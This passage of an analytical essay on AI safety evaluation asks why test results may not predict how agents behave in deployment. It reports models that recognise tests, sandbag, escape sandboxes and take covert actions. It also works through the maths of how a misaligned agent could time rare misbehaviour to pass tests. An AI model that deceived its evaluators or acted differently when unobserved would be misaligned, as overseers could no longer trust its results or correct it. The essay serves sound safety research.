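Anthropic also ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. The company can't work out from the overall rate alone how Mythos 5.2 behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. If the model had suspected a test in nine scenarios out of ten and never escaped in those, its rate in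 the rest would have been 31 per cent. These proportions are invented, and there is some evidence against such an extreme case. Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often than Mythos 5.2 and still had a rate of only 3.3 per cent, so a low rate does not require unusually frequent suspicion.

A model may also recognise a test without saying so in its stated reasoning. The LessWrong post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that an examination of Mythos's internal activity found that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without any sign of this in its reasoning. The post adds that METR, in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, named evaluation awareness as its main concern about the alignment assessment. METR marked its agreement as "Uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 could not be hiding misaligned goals.

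According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models recognised evaluations and changed their behaviour in some scenarios. It thinks models may recognise tests more consistently, and understand more about how people monitor them, than its researchers believe. The company is particularly concerned about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A model might do this to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring. A weak result on a dangerous task could therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it is hiding it.

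Evaluators also have to decide how to count conversations in which a model says it might be in a test. An automated auditor may rewind the conversation after such a remark and try a different message. If the model doesn't repeat the remark, the evaluator could count the conversation as showing awareness because the remark appeared in one branch, or not count it because the remark was absent from the last branch. A company comparing two models has to apply the same rule to both.

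A model's behaviour can depend more on what it thinks a test is for than on whether it suspects a test. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of Claude 3.7 in a biology test whose documentation said that a high score would prevent deployment. The model worked out the correct answers, then planned to get some wrong to stay under the threshold. It changed its mind and submitted the correct answers because the setup looked like a test of whether it would give wrong answers on purpose. It believed throughout that it was being tested, and changed its plan only when its view of the test's purpose changed.

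### Changing the signs of a test

To find out whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, an experimenter has to change that recognition and hold the rest of the situation fixed. Anthropic tried this with Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content", which had grown stronger during training. The model then mentioned tests much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more.

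That is evidence of changed behaviour but, as Transformer notes, not of a hidden bad character, because Sonnet 4.5 still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models after the suppression. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test reminded the model of its ethical principles. The motive hardly matters for estimating a purge rate, because if signs of a test remind the data agent to be careful, it will be less careful without them.

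OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the models o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against covert misbehaviour, and the rate of such misbehaviour fell from about 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the researchers also showed a causal link between recognising a test and behaving better, so part of the improvement may exist only in tests. Hobbhahn says that some of Apollo's alignment training with o3 at least doubled that model's awareness of being evaluated. Training meant to make a model safer may therefore also make its test results harder to interpret.

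However, the effect can be small. In Anthropic's replays, stronger signs that the target was real barely changed how often Mythos 5 acted outside its sandbox. Models can also misbehave when they suspect a test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of stated evaluation awareness that Apollo had seen. The model named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning traps that tempt a model to misbehave. It still took covert actions and sandbagged to stay in deployment.

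Changing a model's internal activity has side effects that are hard to separate from the effect being studied. A representation of suspicious content probably helps a model notice fraud as well as tests, so suppressing it might make the model more gullible in general. Changing the text the model reads avoids this problem but measures only the response to that text. A model may respond differently when a sentence announces a test than when it infers one from every customer writing in the same style.

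In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instil contrasting beliefs in a model instead of changing what it reads, and use the resulting behaviour to measure whether it is seeking reward. Their motivating example is a well-known game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, but it would have scored perfectly on every test with the coin in its usual place.

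### Worse behaviour in tests than in use

In a study published on 3 November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that all six models they examined heeded warnings less often in a safety test than in real use. The usual fear is the reverse, that systems behave better in tests. Infobae reports that they compared results on the test, called "respecting warnings", with similar situations in anonymised logs from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The differences ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

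The models often recognised the test. In their reasoning, they mentioned being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones. But many misjudged the test's purpose. The overall success rate was 46.1 per cent, but it was 61.3 per cent when a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings and 22.8 per cent when it thought the test was about resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads).

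The data agent could make this kind of mistake. Suppose a text file on volume 7 reads "Do not purge, no other copy exists". In production, the agent treats this as a note from a colleague and leaves the volume alone. On the replica, it treats the note as probably planted by an evaluator to test whether it follows orders from strangers, so it purges the volume.

The figures don't prove that the wrong guess caused the failures. A model may guess "prompt injection" and ignore a warning because the warning looks like an attack, and it might have ignored the same warning in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says only that a model's view of what the test measures can help explain the gap. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they could match the test cases with real ones only approximately, and that six models are too few for firm conclusions.

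OpenAI still sees some value in the test, because models that did better in it also tended to do better in real use. The company could use such a test to choose between two agents, but not to determine either agent's rate in production, because the gap between test and production rates was more than three times as large for one model as for another.

If a test always made systems look worse than they are, so that p_test was always higher than p_use, a low rate in the test would guarantee a low rate in deployment. But these results give no reason to expect the bias to stay in that direction. The models did much better when they guessed the purpose correctly, and a later model may guess correctly more often. Its score would then rise even if its behaviour in real use stayed the same.

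The awareness figures also give a minimum for the mismatch between test and deployment. A model's history includes whether its reasoning mentions a test. For each of the six models, such mentions were at least 57.0 − 23.5 = 33.5 percentage points more common in the test cases than in the real ones. If the measured rates are accurate, the total variation distance d between the two sets of histories was therefore at least 0.335. The bound p_use ≤ p_test + d would then allow a purge rate of more than 33 per cent in deployment even if the rate in testing were zero.

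A closer imitation of real use can remove much of this difference. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a different model continue from the same point. When the model uses tools, another language model simulates their outputs from a snapshot of the files and a record of the original session. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models showed evaluation awareness about as often in these simulations as in production, unlike in traditional evaluations. The simulations also estimated the frequency of misbehaviour better than the previous model's production rate did in 8 of 11 comparisons where that frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

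Equal rates of awareness in tests and real use are a good sign, but they do not show that models observe the same things in both, because two environments can produce one event equally often and still differ widely on another. OpenAI warns that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can reveal a simulation, and that the next generation of models may recognise a test that the previous one did not. It also uses "metagaming" for a wider habit of reasoning about how others will judge or oversee the model's work, which may influence behaviour even when the model has not concluded whether it is being tested.

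These comparisons all depend on records of real use. Developers can count how often a model ignores a warning in production because it happens regularly and somebody can usually repair the damage. Checking a test for irreversible catastrophic actions this way would require a production record that included a catastrophe. A model that handles common faults the same way in simulation and in real use may still behave differently between the two when it could cause a catastrophe, so extending the comparison to that case requires assuming that the match holds there too.

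### What an agent gains by waiting

Kovařík and colleagues ask what a system would do if it pursued a goal competently and took testing into account. They model testing as a game in which the evaluator tests one copy of a system and deploys another only if the first passes.

In their example, a coding assistant faces 1,000 tests and, if it passes, 10,000 real tasks. In each, it can write secure code or plant a vulnerability. The company begins with even odds that the assistant is misaligned, that is, that it prefers to plant vulnerabilities. If misaligned assistants planted them at a fixed rate of 1 per cent in both tests and real tasks, a clean test record would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But a strategic misaligned assistant that can identify the tests, and cares only about what happens in deployment, will write secure code in all 1,000 and plant vulnerabilities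 afterwards, so its clean record gives no information about its behaviour in real use.

An assistant that cannot identify the tests must choose a single rate p for tests and real tasks alike. Suppose each vulnerability in deployment is worth 1 to it, while secure code is worth nothing. It will choose p to maximise

(1 − p)^1,000 × 10,000p,

which is its chance of passing multiplied by the number of vulnerabilities it can expect to plant if it passes. The best choice is p = 1/1,001. The assistant then has a 37 per cent chance of passing, and plants about ten vulnerabilities if it does. Testing has limited the damage even when it fails to catch the assistant.

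According to their formula, an assistant that places even a small value on legitimate work has no incentive to plant vulnerabilities. If each piece of secure code in deployment is worth at least 1/1,001 to the assistant, its best rate of planting them is zero, because it would lose more by failing the test than it could gain from the vulnerabilities.

The result is much less comforting when a single success is enough. Suppose the data agent wants to destroy the database once and cares about nothing else. With the same numbers of tests and real jobs, it maximises

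(1 − p)^1,000 × [1 − (1 − p)^10,000].

The agent's best rate is now about 0.00024 per job. At that rate, it passes the test 79 per cent of the time, and if it passes, it has a 91 per cent chance of destroying the database during deployment. Its chance of doing both is about 72 per cent, even though it never knows whether it is in a test. To bring that below 5 per cent, the company would need about seven times as many test jobs as real ones.

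AI systems are more likely to be able to tell tests from real use some of the time than always or never. Kovařík and colleagues consider a system that usually sees nothing informative but occasionally finds a "smoking gun", an observation that could arise only in a test or only in deployment. If smoking guns are common in deployment, the system can behave well until it finds one there. More tests are then useless, because the system never misbehaves in any of them. If smoking guns are common in tests and rare in deployment, finding none suggests that the system is in deployment, so it may misbehave whenever it finds none. The evaluator can catch this system in a test that contains no smoking gun, and running more tests makes this more likely.

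An agent that would take an irreversible action only in real use needs to recognise real use just once, so the observation that reveals it can be rare, such as an invoice line that appears only in production.

A simple inequality gives the point at which waiting or misbehaving stops being worthwhile for an agent that cannot tell. Let q be the probability that its present situation is a test, K the penalty it suffers if it misbehaves in a test, and g what it gains by misbehaving in real use. If good behaviour is worth zero, misbehaving is worth (1 − q)g − qK on average, so good behaviour pays if

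qK ≥ (1 − q)g.

With a penalty of K = 1 and a gain of g = 99, q must be at least 0.99, or at least 99 convincing tests for every real situation. If the gain rises to 999,999 and the penalty stays the same, q must be at least 0.999999. Deterrence therefore weakens as a single act becomes more valuable to the agent. An irreversible act may be especially valuable because its benefits last. It may also leave nobody able to penalise the agent afterwards, whereas an operator who discovers ordinary misconduct in deployment can still retrain the agent or switch it off.

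The inequality describes an agent that weighs gains against penalties, and current language models may not reason this way. Kovařík and colleagues warn against applying conclusions from simple theoretical models like this one to reality when their assumptions do not hold. An agent that does weigh its options would act on the probability it assigns to a test, which may differ from the true one. Needham's models guess "test" too often, which would make such an agent more cautious. In Anthropic's incidents, though, a similar belief seems to have made models less cautious.

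The probability q also depends on what the agent has observed. Even if a company runs 99 tests for every real job, q can be close to zero for a history that the tests rarely imitate, such as a month-long outage with thousands of angry customers. It is plausible but unproved that the most consequential settings are generally the hardest to copy, which would make q lowest where g is highest. If a history can arise only in deployment, q is zero, and no penalty for failing a test can deter the agent.

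## Which further assumptions turn test results into a guarantee

An evaluator whose test cannot cover everything in deployment needs another reason to believe that the agent will behave there as it did in the test. Liu names several bridge assumptions that could provide one. The tests might be extended to cover the dangerous histories, the system might be of a kind that cannot change its behaviour arbitrarily outside the tests, or trusted non-behavioural evidence might cover what the tests miss. The company can also rearrange its storage so that a wrong purge does no lasting harm, which requires much less of the agent.

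### Wider coverage

The company can widen its test by drawing scenarios from real work, such as old logs and incidents its staff remember. It then assumes that deployment rarely leads to situations the test could not have produced. If that is true, the ratio bound p_use ≤ C · p_test + u applies with a small u, where u is the probability that a deployment leads to such a situation.

Records of past work give a partial check. Suppose the company has 1,000 monthly logs that it did not use to build the test, and every situation in them also arises in the test. By the rule for clean records, u is at most about 3 in 1,000. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take three million such logs. Old logs also cover only work done by people, and an agent that works faster than any person may create situations that the staff never created.

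No two logs are identical, so someone has to decide when a new situation counts as one already tested. Treating every full disk at a weekend as the same situation assumes the agent reacts to them all in much the same way. That assumption is risky with language models, since Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request often changed the risk by orders of magnitude.

Coverage can also be good on average and poor for a particular user. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests include little snow and whose owner lives where it snows constantly. If one test trip in 1,000 is snowy and nearly all of the owner's trips are, C has to be about 1,000 for that owner, even if it is close to 1 for the whole fleet.

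Real use turns up situations that nobody thought to test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment on long tasks and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, then restored limited access. The new tests cover the kinds of failure that employees encountered, but they may still miss failures that appear only in longer tasks or with different users. If such a failure is an irreversible action, this method adds a test for it only after the harm is done.

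The company can check coverage while the agent is in use. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that developers cannot confirm assumptions about a program's environment until that environment is fixed. They propose verifying the program under those assumptions before deployment and monitoring afterwards whether the assumptions hold. A monitor for the data agent could compare each log with the tested situations and alert a member of staff when it finds something new. If it does so before the agent can purge anything, and misses only one new situation in 100, the leftover term shrinks from u to u/100.

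The monitor has to measure novelty by what matters to the agent, which is hard if nobody knows what that is. Sokolsky and colleagues describe a simpler version of this problem, in which a software library reformats the input before the program reads it. They add a second check before deployment to ensure that an alarm corresponds to a real violation of the assumptions.

### When similar environments produce similar behaviour

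Some restrictions on the system let us extend test results to histories that were not tested. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) examines whether an agent that is safe in one environment is also safe in a similar one. It studies resistance to shutdown, because a power-seeking agent has to stay switched on to use its power. In the paper's model, an agent is safe once it enters one of a set of states that it can never leave, such as being switched off.

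The first result covers agents that come close to maximising a known reward. Suppose that in the test environment, every policy within ε of the best achievable value reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average. Then there is some δ such that, in any environment within distance δ of the test environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best value reaches a safe state in at most N + 1 steps on average. Two environments are close if each state in one has a similar state in the other, where two states are similar if every action earns a similar reward in both and leads to similar states.

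The result requires safe states to be clearly different from all others. Gunter and colleagues show why with an agent that "plays dead". They replace the off state with an imitation that the agent has a tiny probability of leaving at each step. By their measure, the new environment is almost identical to the original, but the agent is never really off. The data agent would pose the same problem if production had a scheduler that occasionally restarted stopped programs and the replica did not.

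In the published construction, every route that led to the real off state leads to the imitation instead, so even an agent that wanted to shut down could not. The example would show the agent's preferences better if both states were available. An optimal agent would then choose the imitation, because it gives slightly more reward.

The conditions are hard to check. The evaluator needs to know the reward the agent maximises and how close to optimal it is. The worst-case time to compute the distance grows with about the fifth power of the number of states, so ten times as many states can take 100,000 times as long. The permitted δ may also be too small to be useful. And an agent that eventually shuts down may do harm first. Gunter and colleagues note that giving any agent a one-in-a-million chance of being switched off at each step would make it "safe" in this sense, even though it would run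 for a million steps on average before shutting down.

Their second result suits language models better because it covers a fixed policy and makes no assumption about rewards. It represents each input by its embedding, the list of numbers that a layer of the model computes from the text, and assumes that the policy's probabilities change at a bounded rate as the embedding changes. Using embeddings helps because a new date on every log line may hardly change them, even though it makes the total variation distance 1.

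The company could define the safe states as those in which a job has ended with every protected volume intact. For sufficiently small changes in the environment, the probability of reaching a safe state then falls by less than the size of the change multiplied by

[1/(1 − λ)] · [1 + 1/(1 − λ)] · (number of safe states),

where λ, the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of transition probabilities, measures how slowly jobs end. If a job has a 1 per cent chance of ending at each step, λ is 0.99, and with one safe state the multiplier is 100 × 101 = 10,100. To keep the increase in risk below one in a million, the change must therefore be smaller than about 10^−10. That figure has to include every shift in the transition probabilities, plus the total movement of the embeddings multiplied by half the number of states and by the policy's maximum rate of change. No realistic replica comes that close.

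Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too weak for practical use. They expect the bounds to get weaker as models become more capable, because a model that is better at telling tests from deployment will have embeddings that lie further apart in the two settings. However, an evaluator with access to the model can measure this distance directly.

### An agent designed to avoid the unprecedented

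Designers could instead build an agent that has a reason to avoid new kinds of action. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent whose actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1 but which believes rewards as low as −L are possible. After a long run of good rewards, a new scheme could raise its reward only slightly but, as far as it knows, could lower it a great deal.

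Suppose L is 1,000 and the agent earns 0.9 per step. A new scheme would earn 1 per step, but with probability p it leads to −1,000 for ever. The scheme is worthwhile only if (1 − p) − 1,000p is greater than 0.9, so p must be below about one in 10,000. If the agent's best available plan has an expected value of −1 or less, a trusted mentor, which may be a person or another AI system, takes over until the agent's confidence recovers. The mentor also takes over at random times so that the agent can learn from it.

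Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. They also prove that the agent's own reward-maximising policy never causes an event before a mentor has caused it, provided that a sufficiently simple program could recognise the event from the history. The proof doesn't use test results, but the mentors have to be safe, and the true environment has to be among those the agent considers possible.

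This protection is limited for the data agent. If the mentors never purge a volume labelled "protected", the first such purge is a simple, unprecedented event, and the theorem could rule it out. But mentors purge expired records every week, so purging in general has precedents. If the log is the same whether or not volume 7 has a second copy, no program that reads only the history can detect that purging the volume would destroy the only copy.

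The mentors would also have to choose most of the actions for a long time. In the capability theorem, the chance of starting a period of mentor control at step t is t^(−1/3). By the millionth step, that chance is 1 per cent and, with a discount factor of 0.99, each period lasts about 230 steps, so the mentors would still choose about 70 per cent of the actions. An agent that makes 10,000 decisions a year would take a century to reach that step.

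The ideal agent is a version of AIXI, a theoretical reward maximiser that no computer can run exactly. Developers may be able to approximate it, but they would need to show that the guarantee still holds for the approximation. The guarantee doesn't apply to a language model just because it acts cautiously during tests.

### Evidence from inside the system

An evaluator who can examine a system's internal activity may be able to tell apart two systems with identical test records. One tool for this is a probe, a small program that reads the activity and reports whether a hidden condition, such as the trigger for a dangerous behaviour, is active. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* calculates how many samples an evaluator would need to estimate deployment risk with a probe.

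The calculation depends on the probe's sensitivity, which is the probability that it flags an input when the trigger is active, and its specificity, which is the probability that it doesn't flag an input when the trigger is inactive. The probe's quality γ is their sum minus 1, so γ is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. If both rates are 0.9, γ is 0.8. Suppose this probe flags 14 per cent of deployment inputs. It would flag 10 per cent even if the trigger never appeared, so the evaluator estimates that the trigger appears in (0.14 − 0.10)/0.8 = 5 per cent of inputs.

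To estimate the risk to within r, with a probability of at most η of a larger error, the theorem asks for

m ≥ 18/(γ²r²) · ln(12/η)

samples from the test and the same number from deployment. With γ = 0.8, r = 0.05 and η = 0.05, that is about 62,000 of each. With r at one in a million, it is about 1.5 × 10^14, which is some 50 million times the number of clean runs that would bound a purge rate at that level under a perfect test.

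False alarms explain much of the difference. If 10 per cent of inputs are flagged falsely, a trigger that appears in one input in a million raises the flagged share by less than 0.0001 percentage points, which is very hard to detect. The evaluator must also know the error rates almost exactly. If the evaluator assumes a specificity of 0.9 but the true value is 0.899, a system with no trigger will seem to have a trigger in 0.125 per cent of inputs, more than 1,000 times the tolerance.

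The printed proof also contains a mistake. It estimates the loss on triggered inputs by combining the average losses on flagged and unflagged inputs, but ignores how many inputs are in each group. If a trigger appears in a fifth of both test and deployment inputs and always causes a loss of 1, while other inputs cause none, the true risk is 0.2. With the same probe as before, the paper's estimate approaches about 0.11 as the evaluator collects more samples. Correcting the weights removes this error, but the corrected estimate needs many more samples when the trigger is rare in the test. The figure of 62,000 is therefore only a rough guide.

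Probes still have an advantage for irreversible actions because the company can run them on production logs without letting the agent act on those logs, so it can look for the trigger without risking the database. If the company has only an approximation of the logs, the difference between the approximate and real distributions adds to the error, much as an imperfect replica does in a behavioural test.

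Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI auditing institute AVERI, argues that outside evaluators can no longer rely on outputs alone. In one experiment with OpenAI's o3, removing the model's reasoning about being evaluated raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. Inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Evaluators can run this experiment only if they are allowed to edit the model's reasoning. Anthropic also analysed the internal activity of Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken awareness of being evaluated 6.5 per cent of the time, while the model mentioned being evaluated only 0.8 per cent of the time.

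Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's full written reasoning, its internal activity and versions with fewer safeguards, and to be able to fine-tune it. It also wants them to have any tools that developers use to suppress a model's awareness of tests. In general, it asks for outside evaluators to have the same access as a developer's own evaluators unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo Research tests models for developers before release, so it would use this access itself, but its examples show that evaluators who see only outputs can miss relevant evidence.

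Internal evidence also needs validation. If a probe wrongly flagged 6 per cent of cases in which a model was unaware, those errors alone could produce nearly all of a 6.5 per cent result. Researchers can measure a probe's accuracy on faults they have planted, because they know when those faults are active. For a natural fault that nobody has found, they have to assume that it would look similar to the planted ones inside the model. Apollo Research argues that training suppresses internal signals less easily than outputs, which is a reason to use both, but researchers still wouldn't know a probe's error rate for a dangerous condition that nobody has observed.

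### Making the purge reversible

Everything so far is meant to show that the agent would not purge the only copy. The company can instead try to make the agent unable to purge it, or to make sure staff could repair the damage.

Suppose a company can tolerate losing its database in one job out of a million. If a purge erases data at once, wrong purges can happen in at most one job out of a million. Suppose instead that the storage system hides a purged volume for 30 days before erasing it, and staff notice 99 per cent of wrong purges in that time. The company can then tolerate a wrong purge in one job out of 10,000. An off-site backup that restores the data in 99 per cent of the remaining cases raises the tolerable rate to one job out of 100.

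| Protection | Tolerable rate of wrong purges | Clean test runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 30-day delay | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 30-day delay and off-site backup | 1 in 100 | 300 |

These protections also reduce the risk from histories that the test cannot reach. If s is the probability that recovery fails after a wrong purge, then

P(permanent loss) ≤ s · (C · p_test + u).

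Recovery reduces both terms, while more testing cannot reduce u. If s is one in 10,000, the unsafe copy that purges volume 7 in 40 per cent of deployments would cause a permanent loss in only 0.004 per cent of them.

The value of s has to reflect recovery from what this agent would do. A backup that survives 99 per cent of disk failures may not survive an agent that can log in to it. If one administrator account controls both protections, they may fail together, and s could be as high as one in 100. Staff can test recovery by deleting harmless volumes and restoring them, and a storage system is far less likely than a language model to detect a drill and behave differently. But a drill can miss an attack on the backup that nobody has thought of.

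Limiting the agent's permissions is meant to prevent the loss altogether. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes a scheme in which a component carries out a protected action only after checking that there is a valid grant for it. The company could withhold the grant for a purge until a second copy of the data had been verified. This makes the purge impossible only if every way to achieve the same effect requires a grant. An agent might have another tool, a separate password or access to an administrative interface that performs no check. The company also has to protect the data itself, because an agent that cannot issue a purge could still encrypt the volume or shorten the backup retention period.

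With this approach, engineers inspect the company's systems instead of relying on an assumption about the agent. The inspection may be large, but engineers can list accounts and permissions, whereas nobody can list everything a language model might do. Backups cannot repair some harms, such as the disclosure of private data, but the company can delay outgoing messages and check them before they are sent.

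### Releasing a system in stages

Staged release limits how much a first failure can destroy. Suppose 1,000 companies want the data agent, and each year it would destroy the databases of one in 100 companies that use it. If the developer starts with ten companies, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one loses its database in the first year. With 100 companies, the chance is about 63 per cent. If the developer notices the first loss and switches off every agent before a second occurs, only one database is lost. Releasing the agent to all 1,000 companies would destroy about ten databases in a year.

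The method works only if failures happen one at a time. Agents that all purge on the same date would destroy every database in the current stage before anyone could respond. An agent might also behave differently once it manages more companies or has wider permissions, so an early stage without failures doesn't show that a later one is safe. If the first failure would destroy something that everyone depends on, making the first stage smaller doesn't help unless it also limits what the agent can reach.

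OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides development into research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolating and monitoring models, because it cannot yet fully trust their alignment to prevent harm. OpenAI considers training frontier models without live internet access to be responsible. As models gain wider access in deployment, their alignment and the controls in the surrounding system become more important.

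OpenAI checks the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to escape, access the internet or contact agents they should not be able to reach. If no attempt succeeds, the result is hard to interpret, as it is whenever a search for failures finds none. A model might also hide a weakness it had found so that it could escape later. The check is more convincing if people and other tools search for weaknesses too.

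### Safety cases

Developers need a way to combine these kinds of evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers adopted them. In its sketches of safety cases for AI, Anthropic says a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. It aims instead for an argument that others can check, ideally one that bounds the probability of catastrophe.

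The formula for permanent loss can serve as the outline of a small safety case. Suppose the data agent completes 10,000 test runs without a wrong purge, so p_test is at most about 3 in 10,000. The company argues that C is at most 2, that u is at most one in 1,000 and that recovery fails once in 10,000 wrong purges. The bound is then

0.0001 × (2 × 0.0003 + 0.001) = 0.00000016

per job, or about two in a million over twelve monthly jobs. Testing supplies only the 0.0003. Engineers have to justify the other figures separately, and an error in any of them changes the conclusion. If the delay and the backup share a weakness that raises the chance of failed recovery to one in 100, the bound becomes 100 times larger, even though the test record is the same.

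The argument also needs a stated scope. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) defines a certificate as a bound on reliability together with its assumptions and scope. The scope consists of the mix of tasks, the model versions and how the agents are connected, so a new model version or a different mix of tasks needs a new certificate. The company would have to add its backup system and the agent's permissions to the scope, because its bound depends on them just as much.

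In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. Developers would have to make the safety argument earlier, during training, when a model may already be able to act on the outside world. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

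Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the proposal might not be enough but that implementing it fully would be a great improvement. He also reports that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor in alignment tests. The model was less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission. OpenAI could decide against release without knowing how often this would happen in deployment, but it would have needed a much stronger argument to treat a good result as proof that the model was safe.

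Anthropic's models sometimes recognise tests and change their behaviour, so its risk reports also need evidence beyond good results in alignment tests. Monitoring and restricted permissions can support a claim of low risk even if the model has hidden goals, provided they would still work if the model tried to get around them.
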